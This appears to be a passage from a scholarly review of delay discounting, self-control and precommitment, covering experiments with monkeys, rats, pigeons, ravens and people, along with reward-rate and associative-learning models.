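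When cued and ordinary trials alternated in blocks of about 200, both monkeys discounted as steeply on cued trials as on ordinary ones. Discounting dropped only after the experimenters switched to cued sessions alone, and rose again when they went back to ordinary ones, so the monkeys weren't simply reacting to the extra information on each trial. Pearson and colleagues think the reason is how the monkeys learn, since they may credit a choice with what happens up to the reward and largely ignore what comes after. The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that the monkeys coped with a demanding task by choosing based on the amount of juice alone for all but the shortest delays. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it used only two animals and one had a long break before its final sessions.

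### Taking the delay away

The account also predicts that if an experimenter removes the post-reward delay, so that the quick option earns more, animals that follow their reward rate should start taking the small reward.

Sato, Sakai and Hirata (2021), in *Computerized intertemporal choice task in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with/without postreward delay*, tested this with four chimpanzees at touchscreens. Squares on the screen stood for food pellets, and their height showed the delay. All four chimpanzees preferred the larger reward when a post-reward delay made the trials equally long. Without that delay, two switched to the smaller reward, which raised their reward rate. Someone who saw only the task without the post-reward delay might call those two impatient, even though they had adapted best to the change.

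In an experiment by Genty and colleagues (2012), described by Sato and colleagues, human participants also chose the larger-later reward more often when post-reward delays made all trials the same length than when the gap between trials was fixed.

Other animals respond less to the delay after the reward. According to Sato's survey of earlier work, the choices of starlings, blue jays and tamarins fit a rule that ignores this delay. Pigeons and rats take some account of it, but much less than they do of the amount of food or the delay before the food.

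Reward rate can't explain every patient choice either. In Rosati and colleagues (2007), chimpanzees waited about 2 minutes for six slices of grape rather than take two immediately, longer than a reward-maximising model predicted. They may simply have reached for the larger helping because they could see the grapes. Sato used squares instead of visible food partly to reduce this problem.

### Patient foragers

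An animal in the wild often has to decide whether to keep feeding where it is or move on, but it rarely chooses between two rewards side by side. Some behavioural ecologists, including Stephens and Anderson in work on blue jays (2001), have argued that a short-sighted rule works well for decisions to stay or leave. The rule is to divide each option's next reward by the time until it comes and choose the option with the higher result.

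Suppose a jay takes 5 seconds to reach a patch, finds one unit of food after 1 second there, and can get a second unit by staying another 4 seconds. If it always leaves after the first unit, it gets one unit every 6 seconds, or 10 a minute. If it always stays for the second, it gets two units every 10 seconds, or 12 a minute. The short-sighted rule of choosing the shorter wait for the next unit also favors staying, because that unit is 4 seconds away if the jay stays and 6 seconds away if it leaves.

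The same food and times can also be used in a choice task. After a 5-second gap, the jay chooses between one unit after 1 second and two units after 5 seconds. The long-run rates are still 10 and 12 units a minute, so the jay should wait. But under the short-sighted rule, it compares 1 unit per second with 0.4 and picks the small reward. A jay that used the short-sighted rule in both tasks would look patient in the first and impatient in the second.

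This may be why real animals tend to do better at foraging than their discount functions predict, as Blanchard and Hayden (2015) found in monkeys and Carter and Redish (2016) in rats. If *k* measured a general attitude to later rewards, the value estimated from an animal's intertemporal choices should also have predicted its foraging.

There are at least two possible explanations. The animals may understand foraging tasks but not choice tasks, because evolution or experience has prepared them for foraging. Or they may misunderstand both equally, but lose food as a result only in choice tasks. The jay in the example fits the second explanation, since it ignores everything after the next reward in both tasks.

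In a 2016 review, Hayden concludes from findings like these that animals may discount only weakly, or not at all, and that laboratory tasks may greatly overestimate how much they discount. He also suggests that human and animal discount curves may both be hyperbolic by coincidence, though researchers use the shared shape to justify comparing them. The algebra shows that a monkey can produce a hyperbola by undercounting the time after each reward. But a person answering a questionnaire about payments in 61 days has no next trial to get to, so the human curve must have some other cause.

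Monkeys' choices between sequences of rewards also count against steep discounting. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports that monkeys preferred sequences in which the rewards increased over time. A discounter would want the largest reward first, so a discount function could explain this preference only if it gave later rewards more weight than earlier ones. Yet the same monkeys discounted at ordinary rates in standard tasks. They may discount steeply and have a stronger preference for improvement, but then *k* would be a poor guide to what they will choose when the task changes.

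### Rats that noticed the delay

The best evidence against the reward-rate account comes from Kane and colleagues, who tested two groups of eight rats on a foraging task. A rat pressed a lever for sugar water and got a little less each time. It could switch to a lever on the other side of the box that gave the full amount again, but it had to wait first. The rats stayed at a lever longer when the wait was longer, as an animal maximising its reward rate should, but they always stayed somewhat too long to maximise it.

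One experiment varied when the reward came within a harvest but kept every harvest at 15 seconds. In one condition rats got sugar water immediately, and in the other they got it after 3 seconds and the delay afterwards was 3 seconds shorter. The reward rate was identical, but rats left the patch about two harvests earlier when they had to wait for the reward. Both steep discounting and undercounting of post-reward delays predict this.

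Kane and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in a second experiment, with the other group of rats, by changing only the delay after the reward, from 3 seconds to 12. The extra delay made each harvest take longer, so a rat that noticed it should leave sooner, and the rats did, by about 1.4 harvests. If they had been underestimating the delay, they should also have overstayed by more when it was longer, because the underestimate would have been larger. Kane and colleagues found no significant difference in overstaying between the two delays.

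The same rats then did a standard choice task in two versions. In one, the post-reward delay was constant, so waiting for the larger reward lowered the reward rate. In the other, all trials were equally long, so waiting didn't lower it. A rat that fully counted the time after the reward would ignore the delay before it in the equal-length version, while a rat that looked only at the next reward would be put off by that delay equally in both. The rats were in between, since the delay put them off in both versions but about two thirds as strongly in the equal-length one.

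Kane and colleagues compared several models of these results, including some in which rats undercounted post-reward delays. The best fit in both tasks came from quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which in their version is a weighted average of two exponential curves, one steep and one shallow:

*V* = *A* × [*ω*e^(−*βD*) + (1 − *ω*)e^(−*δD*)]

Here *ω* sets the weight of the first curve, and *β* and *δ* set how quickly the two curves fall. For three of the eight rats, a function fitted to their foraging predicted their side-by-side choices better than one fitted to other side-by-side choices. This counts in the theory's favor, because earlier studies had found that it could not connect the two tasks. The theory did less well at predicting foraging from side-by-side choices. For all eight rats, functions fitted to foraging predicted foraging better than functions fitted to side-by-side choices did.

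The conclusion that the rats weren't underestimating the delay depends partly on a test of eight animals that found no difference, and a test that small could have missed a modest underestimate. Kane and colleagues also allow that some other distortion in how rats perceive time might explain the result. A 2017 study of people by Seinstra, Sellitto and Kalenscher found the opposite, that reward-rate maximisation explained both foraging and delayed choices better than standard hyperbolic discounting.

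The discounting and rate-maximisation accounts are closely related. Kane's model adds up all the rewards the rat can expect, including those on later trials, and discounts each by its delay. As discounting weakens, the model turns into long-run rate maximisation. Versions that included all future rewards fitted the choice data better than those that included only the next reward, and they gave lower discount rates. A rat that discounts in this way still takes account of what comes after its next reward, so the steepness of a curve fitted to single trials is a poor guide to how far into the future consequences affect its choices.

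### What a second costs

Some of the disagreement is about how an animal that maximised its reward rate would behave. An animal waiting for one reward can't use that time to get others, and this alone lowers the value of delayed rewards.

Suppose a starling spends *t* seconds on other things between offers and picks up food at a rate of *c* units per second during that time. Taking an offer of *A* units after *D* seconds, every time it comes, is as good for the starling's overall intake as taking an immediate reward of

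*V* = (*A* − *cD*)/(1 + *D*/*t*)

The *cD* in the numerator is the food the bird could have found elsewhere during the delay. The denominator accounts for the longer round, which spreads the same food over more time. If *t* is 10 seconds and *c* is 0.2, an offer of 4 units after 5 seconds is worth (4 − 1)/1.5, or 2 units now, which is 50 per cent of its amount. An offer of 8 units after the same delay is worth 4.67, or 58 per cent of its amount. The starling seems to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, as people do with money, even though it doesn't prefer earlier rewards for their own sake.

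The formula also suggests why foragers might do well when choosers do badly. Suppose the starling knows how much food it finds per second elsewhere but thinks it spends only 2 seconds between offers instead of 10. The 4 units after 5 seconds now seem worth 3/3.5, or about 0.86 units. If the bird can have 1.5 units immediately instead, it will wrongly take them. But if it only has to accept the 4 units or carry on searching, it will rightly accept, because *V* is still above zero. Whether *V* is positive depends only on *A*, *c* and *D*, so the mistake about *t* doesn't affect this decision.

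Theorists disagree about why animals would undercount the time around a reward. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* explains it as a sensible way to save effort, since tracking time accurately takes effort and accuracy is more useful before the reward, when the animal's actions have more influence on what it gets. In a simulation based on this idea, the subject timed the period before the reward more precisely and underestimated the period after it, as Blanchard's monkeys did. Namboodiri and colleagues likewise argue that many apparent flaws in choices about time are signs of good decision-making by animals with limited experience. Kane and colleagues discuss a version of this idea in which an animal maximises its reward rate over a limited stretch of time, which would also make its choices look hyperbolic.

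Researchers still dispute whether animals give more weight to a delay before the reward than to the same delay afterwards because they want rewards earlier or because they misjudge how long things take. Cueing the post-reward delay is a promising test, since perfect information should remove a misjudgement but not a preference. In Pearson's experiment, cueing removed most of the discounting. The remaining *k* of 0.04 to 0.11 could reflect a real preference for earlier juice or a part of the delay that the monkeys still failed to count.

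## Waiting as a learned strategy

A monkey that misjudges the delay after its juice is still comparing what two options will bring. On the learned-strategy account, an animal may wait only because waiting has been rewarded before, without representing the food to come. A light that comes on during the delay can also strengthen waiting, because it has regularly come before food and so become rewarding itself. Psychologists call such a light a conditioned reinforcer.

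The best evidence for this account is that experimenters can make impatient animals patient by changing their training and nothing else.

### Fading out the delay

Mazur and Logue (1978), in *Choice in a “self-control” paradigm*, gave pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of grain immediately and 6 seconds of grain after a 6-second delay. Four control birds faced this choice from the start and almost never waited. Four other birds began with a 6-second delay before either reward, so they had no reason to take the small one. Over more than 11,000 trials, the experimenters gradually shortened the delay to the small reward until it was immediate. The trained birds then chose the larger reward much more often than the control birds, even though both groups now faced the same choice.

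This procedure is called fading. Logue (1988), in *Research on self-control*, reports that it works only if the change is gradual, and that its effects can last at least a year. Pigeons given the first and last choices without the steps in between nearly always took the small reward.

The trained birds may have kept pecking one key out of habit because they never had a strong enough reason to stop. Mazur and Logue tested this by switching what the two keys produced. Two of the four birds still preferred the larger reward, so those two did not just prefer a particular key.

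A formula that Logue uses for such choices shows why the switch matters. *B* is the number of choices of a key, *A* the amount of food it gives and *D* the delay, with L and R for the left and right keys:

*B*<sub>L</sub>/*B*<sub>R</sub> = *b* × (*A*<sub>L</sub>/*A*<sub>R</sub>)^*s* × (*D*<sub>R</sub>/*D*<sub>L</sub>)^*d*

Here *b* is a bias towards the left key, *s* is the bird's sensitivity to amount and *d* is its sensitivity to delay. Suppose the larger reward is on the left, the "immediate" reward arrives after 0.1 seconds, and *b*, *s* and *d* are all 1. The ratio is 3 × 1/60, or 0.05, so the bird chooses the larger reward once for every 20 times it chooses the smaller.

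Training could bring this bird to an even split either by raising the bias *b* to 20 or by lowering the sensitivity to delay, *d*, to about 0.27. Before the switch, both versions of the bird choose identically. Afterwards, the biased bird chooses the larger reward only once for every 400 choices of the smaller until it relearns, while the less delay-sensitive bird still splits its choices evenly. A defender of the discounting account could therefore accept the fading result and say that training made some of the birds discount less steeply.

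However, fading does not necessarily teach a bird to hold out. In the 1984 experiment with eight pigeons that could change their choice during the delay, the experimenters also used fading, this time by slowly lengthening the delay to the larger reward. According to Logue, these birds chose the larger reward at the start of a trial as often as the birds in the earlier studies had, but many then switched to the small reward while they were waiting. Logue concludes that the earlier birds had seemed self-controlled because, once their training had led them to peck for the larger reward, the apparatus gave them no chance to switch.

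### Rats that practised waiting

Fading trains the same choice that the experimenter later tests, but rats also become more patient after practice in which they make no choice between rewards. In delay-exposure training, a rat presses a lever at the back of its chamber, a light stays on for 17.5 seconds, and two food pellets arrive. Rats in a comparison group get the pellets as soon as they press. After months of daily sessions, both groups choose between one pellet immediately and three pellets after 0, 15 or 30 seconds.

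Stein, Renda and colleagues (2014), in *Impulsive Choice, Alcohol Consumption, and Pre-Exposure to Delayed Rewards*, trained 32 rats with the delay and 30 without it. The rats trained with the delay chose the larger reward more often at both the 15-second and 30-second delays. According to Renda (2018), in *Changing Nonhuman Impulsive Choice*, a rat picked at random from the delay group would be more patient than one from the other group about 82 per cent of the time.

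Renda's experiment with 12 rats found an even larger difference, with a figure of 99 per cent just after training and 92 per cent when she retested the rats 120 days later. She excluded one rat that always favoured one side, which left only five in the delay group and six in the other, so the exact figures are not very reliable. It is more informative that the difference lasted 120 days, which Renda estimates is equivalent to about 11 human years.

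These comparisons don't show whether practice with delays makes rats patient or practice with immediate food makes them impatient. To find out, Renda, Rung and colleagues tested three groups of 17 rats before and after a training period in *Impulsive Choice and Pre-Exposure to Delays*. One group practised with delays, one practised with immediate food, and one had no training. The rats that practised with delays became much more patient. The other two groups changed only slightly and did not differ from each other.

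It is less clear what the rats learned. They trained on the back lever and chose between two others on the front wall, so it was not a habit of pressing one lever. Every press in training earned two pellets, so it was not a habit of picking three pellets over one either. But a light stayed on during the delay in training and again when a rat chose the larger-later option in the test. If thousands of pairings with food had made the light rewarding, choosing the larger-later option would have brought an immediate reward, and the rat would not have needed to look 30 seconds ahead.

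In *Delay-Exposure Training Reduces Aversion to Delay-Signaling Stimuli*, a study of 57 rats, Peck, Rung and colleagues found that the training made the rats less averse to stimuli that signalled a delay. This could mean that the light had become rewarding, or that the rats had come to find waiting less unpleasant, as Mischel's children did when they had a Slinky. The rats may also have learned to trust the apparatus. A rat that completed every trial in 120 sessions had seen food arrive after the delay 9,600 times, so the expectation account also predicts that it would wait.

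An experimenter could help distinguish between these explanations by leaving the light off in the choice test. The rats should become much less patient if the light had been rewarding them, but stay patient if they had learned that delayed food reliably comes. Even then, the unfamiliar darkness might make them somewhat doubt that the food will come.

The rats remained sensitive to delay despite the training. Renda found that, towards the end of training, the delay group pressed the lever more slowly and missed more trials than the group that got its food immediately. Training with delays also did not make rats more restrained in every respect. In an earlier experiment that Stein and colleagues describe, rats trained this way made more patient choices about food but drank more alcohol.

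Training a general mental ability had less effect. Renda had rats practise remembering, for longer and longer intervals, which of two levers had appeared. Their memory on the task improved, but they became no more willing to wait for food.

Logue cites experiments by Eisenberger and colleagues in which practice with delays or effort also made rats and children more likely to choose a larger reward that required more of the same. A difference in patience between groups that looks innate may therefore partly reflect the delays each group has already experienced. *Previous experience with delays affects delay discounting in animal model of ADHD* (Sjoberg, Ottåsen and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for rats used to study attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

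### Waiting for dinner and waiting for presents

Children also practise waiting, and what they wait for depends partly on where they grow up. Children in Japan commonly wait to eat until everyone at the table is ready, while children in the United States are more used to waiting to open presents. Yanaoka and colleagues (2022) tested children from both countries with food and with wrapped gifts. The Japanese children waited longer for food than for gifts, and the American children did the opposite.

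A general difference in self-control or trust between the countries can't explain this reversal, because either one should have affected both kinds of waiting in the same direction. The discounting account could explain it if American children wanted the gifts more and Japanese children wanted the food more, so a good test of the habit explanation should also measure how much each child wants each reward.

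*Waiting for the better reward* (Ding, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2021) compared 75 Chinese and 61 British children aged three to five. A rotating tray brought a less attractive sticker reward within reach after 5 seconds and a better one after 15. In the experiment that varied whether the children could see the rewards, the Chinese children waited for the better one more often than the British children. Ding and colleagues note that Chinese parents and schools particularly emphasize self-restraint.

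Their result is weaker evidence that children form habits of waiting for specific rewards. Both groups waited only for stickers, so the Chinese children's advantage could come from a habit of waiting, better self-control in general, or other differences between the nurseries. The comparison between food and gifts is stronger evidence because each country's children did better with the reward they were used to waiting for.

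### Ravens, tools and tokens

A pigeon in front of two lit keys responds to things it can see. Waiting seems harder to explain by past reward when an animal prepares for an event and the only related thing in sight is the object it will need. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) reported such behaviour in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. Ravens learned to open a box of food with a tool and to trade a token with a person for food. Later, when the box or the trader was absent, they picked the right object out of several and used it when the opportunity returned. They often chose that object even when they could have had a small piece of food immediately.

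Kabadayi and Osvath took this as evidence of flexible planning. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, used a computer model to simulate this study and an earlier one in which apes saved tools for later. The model learns only by association and has no mechanism for imagining future events, yet it reproduced the pattern of choices the researchers had attributed to planning. In the model, an animal learns the value of an action from what follows it, and the value of an object from what follows the object.

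A simplified example shows how value can pass from food to a token and then to the choice of the token. Suppose the food a raven gets for a token is worth 8 to it, while the token and the choice of it both start at 0. In each training trial, the bird picks up the token and then trades it for the food. After the pick-up, the value of choosing the token moves halfway towards the token's current value, and after the trade, the token's value moves halfway towards the food's.

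1. In the first trial, picking up the token leads to an object worth nothing, so the value of picking it up stays at 0. The trade then leads to food, which raises the token's value from 0 to 4.
2. In the second trial, picking up the token leads to an object worth 4, so the value of picking it up rises to 2. The trade raises the token's value to 6.
3. In the third trial, picking it up leads to an object worth 6, so the value of picking it up rises to 4. The trade raises the token's value to 7.

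A fourth trial would raise the two values to 5.5 and 7.5. The experimenter then sends the trader away and offers the raven the token, a few useless objects and a treat worth 3. The raven takes the token, because 5.5 is more than 3. When the trader comes back hours later, the sight of a person and a token sets off the trade the raven has practised. The raven has given up an immediate treat and gained better food later, without representing the later food when it chose.

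The long delay is less of a problem for this explanation than it seems, because the token got its value in training, when food followed quickly, and only has to keep that value until the test. The bird in the example doesn't need to connect a choice with a reward several hours later.

Defenders of planning can reply that a simulation shows what associative learning could do, not what ravens do. The modeller chooses how fast the simulated bird learns, what it finds valuable at the start and which situations it treats as alike. *Social learning through associative processes* claims that associative learning can produce tool use and self-control, but only with suitable genetic predispositions. If those predispositions are extensive enough, they may already include much of what the model is supposed to explain.

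Lind also argues that researchers who study animal minds underrate associative learning, since artificial systems based on it have beaten people at chess. But the best-known of these systems combine learned values with a search through possible future moves. *Social learning through associative processes* acknowledges that such systems combine associative learning with "other algorithmic elements". Their success shows how powerful learned values can be, but it is poor evidence that learned values can replace looking ahead.

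Another reply is that the simple learner in the example gives the token the same value whether or not anyone will come to trade, so it would take the token even on days when the trader never returns, when a planner would take the treat. If ravens could tell from a signal whether the trader was coming, and chose accordingly, the example couldn't explain their choices. A defender of the associative account could answer that a bird might learn a separate value for the token under each signal. With enough training it could, so the choices that would distinguish planning from association are those the bird makes before that training.

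### Telling a strategy from a plan

Success on a first trial rules out learning during the test but not before it, so it is good evidence only if the relevant learning could not have happened earlier. The raven in the example chooses the token the first time it sees the tray because it learned the value of picking up tokens in training.

A stricter first trial would require the bird to combine things it had learned separately. An experimenter could let a raven pick up tokens while they are worthless, then put a token in front of it at the trading place and teach it to push the token across for food, without ever picking it up or carrying it. If the raven later took a token from a distant tray and brought it to the trader at its first opportunity, the learned value of picking up tokens could not explain this, because picking them up had never led to food. But a valuable object might attract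 the bird in itself, so the experimenter would also need trials in which the bird knew that carrying the token away would be useless.

Transfer tests change the cues but keep the problem the same. A bird that has only learned to peck a green key should do worse with unfamiliar keys than one that understands that a delay leads to more food. Renda's rats passed a modest test of this kind when they moved from the back lever to the front ones. She suggests also testing trained rats in different chambers and with different rewards. But an animal that has practised with many levers and lights may have learned a broader strategy of favouring whatever option starts a delay, which would carry over to new cues. Transfer tests can therefore show how general a strategy is, but not whether the animal is thinking about the reward.

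The third test changes how much the later reward is worth and gives the animal no chance to relearn. Suppose the trader gives cheese for the token and the treat on the tray is a piece of meat. After four training trades, the experimenter lets the raven eat cheese until it wants no more, then offers the tray again. A raven that chooses the token because it wants cheese later should now take the meat, provided it expects to still be full of cheese when the trader arrives. The simple learner still has a value of 5.5 for picking up the token, so it takes the token.

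If the trades continued, the simple learner would take the token four times before the value it assigned to taking it fell below 3. After the first worthless trade, that value would rise from 5.5 to 6.5, because the token was still worth 7.5 when the bird picked it up. The experimenter must therefore look at the first choice after the change, or withhold the outcome of every choice during the test. Otherwise both birds end up taking the meat, and the test no longer distinguishes them.

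Changing an animal's overall hunger would not work as well, because the change has to affect only the later reward. Logue reports that hungrier pigeons came to the food faster but did not become more or less patient. If hunger raises the value of both rewards by the same proportion, a bird that compares future rewards has no reason to change its choice.

Renda's experiments include something similar, though she used it for another purpose. In the middle of testing, she ran a single session in which the larger reward, three pellets, always came immediately. In the 12-rat experiment, both groups then chose it more than 90 per cent of the time, so they had not simply learned to avoid the lever for the larger reward later in each session. But each part of the session began with six trials in which the rat had only one lever to press, so it could discover that the delay was gone before it had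 to choose.

A failure on the outcome-change test also has more than one possible explanation. An animal might plan in a new situation but act from habit in a familiar one, so a test given after thousands of trials may miss an ability the animal had at the start. A pass is easier to interpret, but some associative theories could explain it without planning, because they allow a token's value to fall as soon as the animal loses interest in the food linked to it. A pass is therefore most convincing when the same animal also combines facts it learned separately.

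### Goals that come from training

An animal may be waiting in order to get a reward even if past rewards fully explain how it learned to wait. For example, a girl may have learned to sing during a wait because singing helped her get a treat last time. She might still be singing today to get the marshmallow, and stop if she heard there was none.

Chess programs are an even clearer case. A program rewarded for winning can learn to judge positions well, then use those judgements to compare sequences of moves and give up a piece for a later advantage. The skill comes entirely from training and design, but the sacrifice depends on what the program calculates will follow. If the rules changed so that the later advantage was worthless, a program given the new rules could stop making the sacrifice without further training.

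The learned-strategy account contradicts the third step of the inference only if the strategy works without representing the later reward. Many similar trades in an agent's training record would be a reason to suspect such a strategy, but they would not rule out a goal. All of a trained agent's behaviour comes from training in some sense, and training could have taught it either to repeat a response that was rewarded before or to work out which response will be rewarded and choose it.

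## Do subjects restrict their own later choices?

A history of reward can explain why an animal waits, but it seems less able to explain why a subject would remove a tempting option in advance. Choosing to remove one of your own later options is called commitment, or precommitment. People do this when they buy cigarettes in small quantities, even though buying in bulk would save money. Putting savings in an account that charges heavily for early withdrawal is a looser example, since it leaves the option open but makes it more expensive.

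Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, give two examples of people restricting their own options and explain why they are puzzling. A rational person whose preferences stay the same over time should never do this, because an option they won't take does them no harm. A subject that gives something up to remove an option therefore seems to expect that it would otherwise choose badly, which would mean it is anticipating its own behaviour as well as the reward.

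### A preference that flips with distance

The usual explanation of commitment starts from preference reversal. Consider a pigeon that can have 2 seconds of grain immediately or 4 seconds of grain after 4 seconds, and that discounts hyperbolically with a *k* of 1 per second. If the experimenter pushes both rewards back by *T* seconds, the smaller is worth 2/(1 + *T*) and the larger 4/(5 + *T*), in seconds of immediate grain:

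| Both rewards pushed back by | Smaller-sooner | Larger-later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 second | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The two options are equal in value at 3 seconds, and beyond that the pigeon prefers the larger reward. Ten seconds ahead, it would choose the 4 seconds of grain, but if it could choose again when the 10 seconds were up, it would take the 2 seconds of grain. So it has a reason to remove the later choice while it still prefers the larger reward.

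For other discount rates, the preference flips at 4 − 1/*k* seconds. A bird with a *k* below 0.25 prefers the larger reward even when the smaller one is immediate, so its preference never flips. However steeply a bird discounts, any flip should come before 4 seconds.

Under exponential discounting, the preference never flips, because delaying both rewards equally reduces their values by the same proportion. With a *k* of 1 per second, the larger reward is always worth about 4 per cent as much as the smaller one, so a bird would never commit itself to the larger reward. With a *k* of 0.1, the larger reward is always worth 1.34 times as much, so a bird would have no need to commit itself.

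Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested six pigeons for the reversal, using the same amounts and the same 4-second gap. They varied the delay to the smaller reward from 0.01 to 12 seconds, over 320 sessions in 11 months. All six birds preferred the smaller reward when it was immediate and switched to the larger one as the delays grew. They switched at various delays to the smaller reward, up to 8 seconds. A bird that switched later than 4 seconds would fit the simple formula only if it valued 4 seconds of grain less than twice as much as 2 seconds.

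When the smaller reward became immediate again, four birds went back to it, but the other two kept choosing the larger reward on every trial. For three of the pigeons, the delay before the smaller reward had been reduced from 12 seconds in steps, much like the fading procedure that made Mazur and Logue's birds more patient. For the other three, it had been removed all at once. Each group included one of the two persistent birds, so fading can't explain both.

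Maximising reward rate would also produce the reversal if the birds undercounted the time after each reward. Each trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so the larger reward always brought more grain per session. But a bird that tried to maximise its reward rate and counted only 1 second after each reward would rank the options exactly as in the table. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the birds preferred earlier food for its own sake.

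### Pigeons that give up a choice

In Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment, both keys went dark after the first peck, so a bird could not change its mind. Rachlin and Green had used the same rewards in 1972 to test whether pigeons would give up the chance to change their minds. Each bird first chose between two keys. One led, after *T* seconds, to a choice between the smaller and larger rewards, while the other led, after the same delay, to the larger reward alone.

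When *T* was short, the pigeons chose the key that let them pick between the rewards later, and then took the smaller one. When *T* was long, they chose the key that left them only the larger reward. A bird with consistent preferences would not behave this way. If it preferred the smaller reward, it would keep the choice at every value of *T*, and if it preferred the larger one, it could get it with either key.

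In *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave pigeons a different way to commit to waiting. A pigeon got a small amount of food immediately if it pecked a key and a larger amount later if it didn't. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour earlier in the trial. Pecking it prevented the key for immediate food from appearing, so the bird had to wait for the larger amount. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked this early key.

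Those pecks might have been reflexes set off by the key's association with food. Ainslie tested this by removing the early key's effect on the later option. The birds then left the key alone, so they had been pecking it for its effect. However, seven of the ten never learned to use it, so the experiment shows only that some pigeons can commit themselves.

Subjects can commit to a choice even when the other option remains available. Siegel and Rachlin required pigeons to make a run of pecks before either reward arrived, with the last peck deciding which one. The birds got the larger reward more often than when a single peck was enough. They could have switched keys at any point, but they tended to finish a run on the key where they started it. Siegel and Rachlin called this "soft commitment" because the bird's own run of responses committed it to the choice.

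In *Commitment using punishment*, Green and Rachlin (1996) left the smaller reward available but attached a penalty to it. They first adjusted the rewards until their pigeons preferred the smaller-sooner reward to the larger-later one, and preferred either one to the smaller reward followed by a long blackout, during which the birds could earn nothing. The birds then chose between two routes that both led to a choice between the smaller and larger rewards, but on one route the blackout followed the smaller reward.

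The longer the delay before that final choice, the more the pigeons favoured the route with the penalty. This route resembles a savings account that charges the saver only for withdrawing money. Occasionally a pigeon chose it and still ended up with the outcome it liked least, the smaller reward followed by the blackout.

### Four versions of the same wait

Crockett and colleagues compared commitment with other ways people wait for a reward. They tested 58 heterosexual men in Cambridge and another 20 in a brain scanner in Amsterdam. The rewards were pictures of women in lingerie and swimwear, which each man had rated beforehand. The small reward was a picture he liked mildly, and the large reward was one he liked more. The large reward came after about 4, 7 or 10 seconds, and he saw the delay on the screen before choosing.

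Each man did four tasks, with 42 trials of each:

| Task | What he chose at the start | Whether he could take the small reward during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Small or large reward | No |
| Willpower | Nothing | Yes |
| Precommitment | Whether to bind himself to the large reward | Only if he had not bound himself |
| Opt-out | Small or large reward | Yes |

Every trial lasted 19 seconds and the men knew this, so taking the small reward did not bring the next trial sooner. The four tasks offered the same rewards after the same delays, so the men should have done about equally well in all of them if they had only been comparing the two pictures and the wait.

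Participants got the large reward most often in the precommitment task. In the Cambridge group, the average gain from precommitment was about 0.74 standard deviations over the opt-out task, 0.69 over the willpower task and 0.45 over the choice task, with each gain divided by its own standard deviation across people. The Amsterdam group also did better with precommitment than with willpower or opting out, but its advantage over the choice task was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison with the choice task matters because choosing the large reward there was also binding. One difference is that the small reward was available from the start in the choice task, but only once the wait had begun in the precommitment task.

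Crockett and colleagues also report that precommitment helped impulsive men most, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 in the two groups. Part of each correlation comes from how they calculated it. They measured a man's impulsivity by how often he took the small reward in the willpower task, and his gain from precommitment by comparing his results in that condition with his average in the other three tasks, including the willpower task. A man who happened to do badly on the willpower trials would automatically look both more impulsive and more helped by precommitment.

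In the opt-out task, men often chose the large reward but switched to the small one during the wait. They switched more often when the wait was longer. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't predict these reversals, because the small reward was available immediately from the start and only the large one got closer. Like Mischel's children, the men may have found the waiting unpleasant.

In a later human study, *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people also committed themselves when they hardly seemed to need it. They bound themselves to a delayed larger reward on 49 per cent of the trials that allowed it. Their estimated chance of getting that reward was 77 per cent on those trials and 71 per cent on ordinary ones. Yet on ordinary trials they abandoned a wait only 1.7 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent of participants never did. Preventing all those lapses would have added less than 2 percentage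 points, so most of the 6-point gain must have come from people choosing the larger reward more often in the first place, perhaps because binding themselves spared them the effort of holding out.

### Commitment without foresight

A pigeon in Rachlin and Green's experiment could commit itself without knowing that it would be tempted. After enough trials, it had learned that one key led to 2 seconds of grain after *T* seconds and the other to 4 seconds of grain after *T* + 4 seconds, and it only had to compare these outcomes. The first key led to the smaller reward because of the pigeon's own later peck, but the comparison would have been the same if the apparatus had delivered that reward automatically.

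A bird that wrongly predicted its own behaviour might even do worse. When the rewards are 10 seconds away, it prefers the larger one. If it expects to keep that preference, it will think both keys lead to 4 seconds of grain and see no reason to commit itself.

Ainslie's three pigeons might have learned a chain of responses. When a bird happened to peck the early key, the larger reward followed, which would strengthen the peck. Once the key had no effect, the bird would usually take the smaller reward, and the early pecking would weaken. Ainslie's control therefore rules out an attraction to the key itself but not this kind of learning. He described commitment as a "learnable device". An experimenter could distinguish such a chain from a comparison of outcomes by changing the later reward, as in the test with the raven and the cheese.

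Computer models can also commit themselves without any insight. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, review their tests of four models based on temporal-difference learning, a method in which an agent estimates the value of a situation from the reward it brings and the discounted value of the next situation. Only one of the four could commit. The other three discounted hyperbolically only in special cases, such as across a single step. Their discounting started again at each new step, so an agent that preferred the smaller reward at the moment of choice also preferred it from further back.

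The model that succeeded averages the values assigned by many simple learners, each of which discounts exponentially at its own rate. Two learners are enough to show how this works. Each second of delay removes 80 per cent of a reward's remaining value for the first learner and 10 per cent for the second. The first always assigns a higher value to 2 seconds of grain than to 4 seconds of grain delivered 4 seconds later, and the second always assigns a higher value to the larger reward. When the smaller reward is immediate, it has the higher average value, at 2.00 compared with 1.32. When both rewards are 4 seconds further away, the larger reward has the higher average value, at 0.86 compared with 0.66.

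The combined preference flips even though neither learner's own preference changes, because the impatient learner gives distant rewards almost no value and so has little effect on the average when both rewards are far away. Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out that a mechanism like this could operate within a single habit system, with no conscious anticipation of a change of mind. They also consider an alternative in which a deliberative system always prefers the larger reward, but a reflexive attraction to nearby food takes over when the smaller reward is close. The deliberative system might well then foresee the problem and act to prevent it. They say that nobody yet knows how far commitment depends on such foresight.

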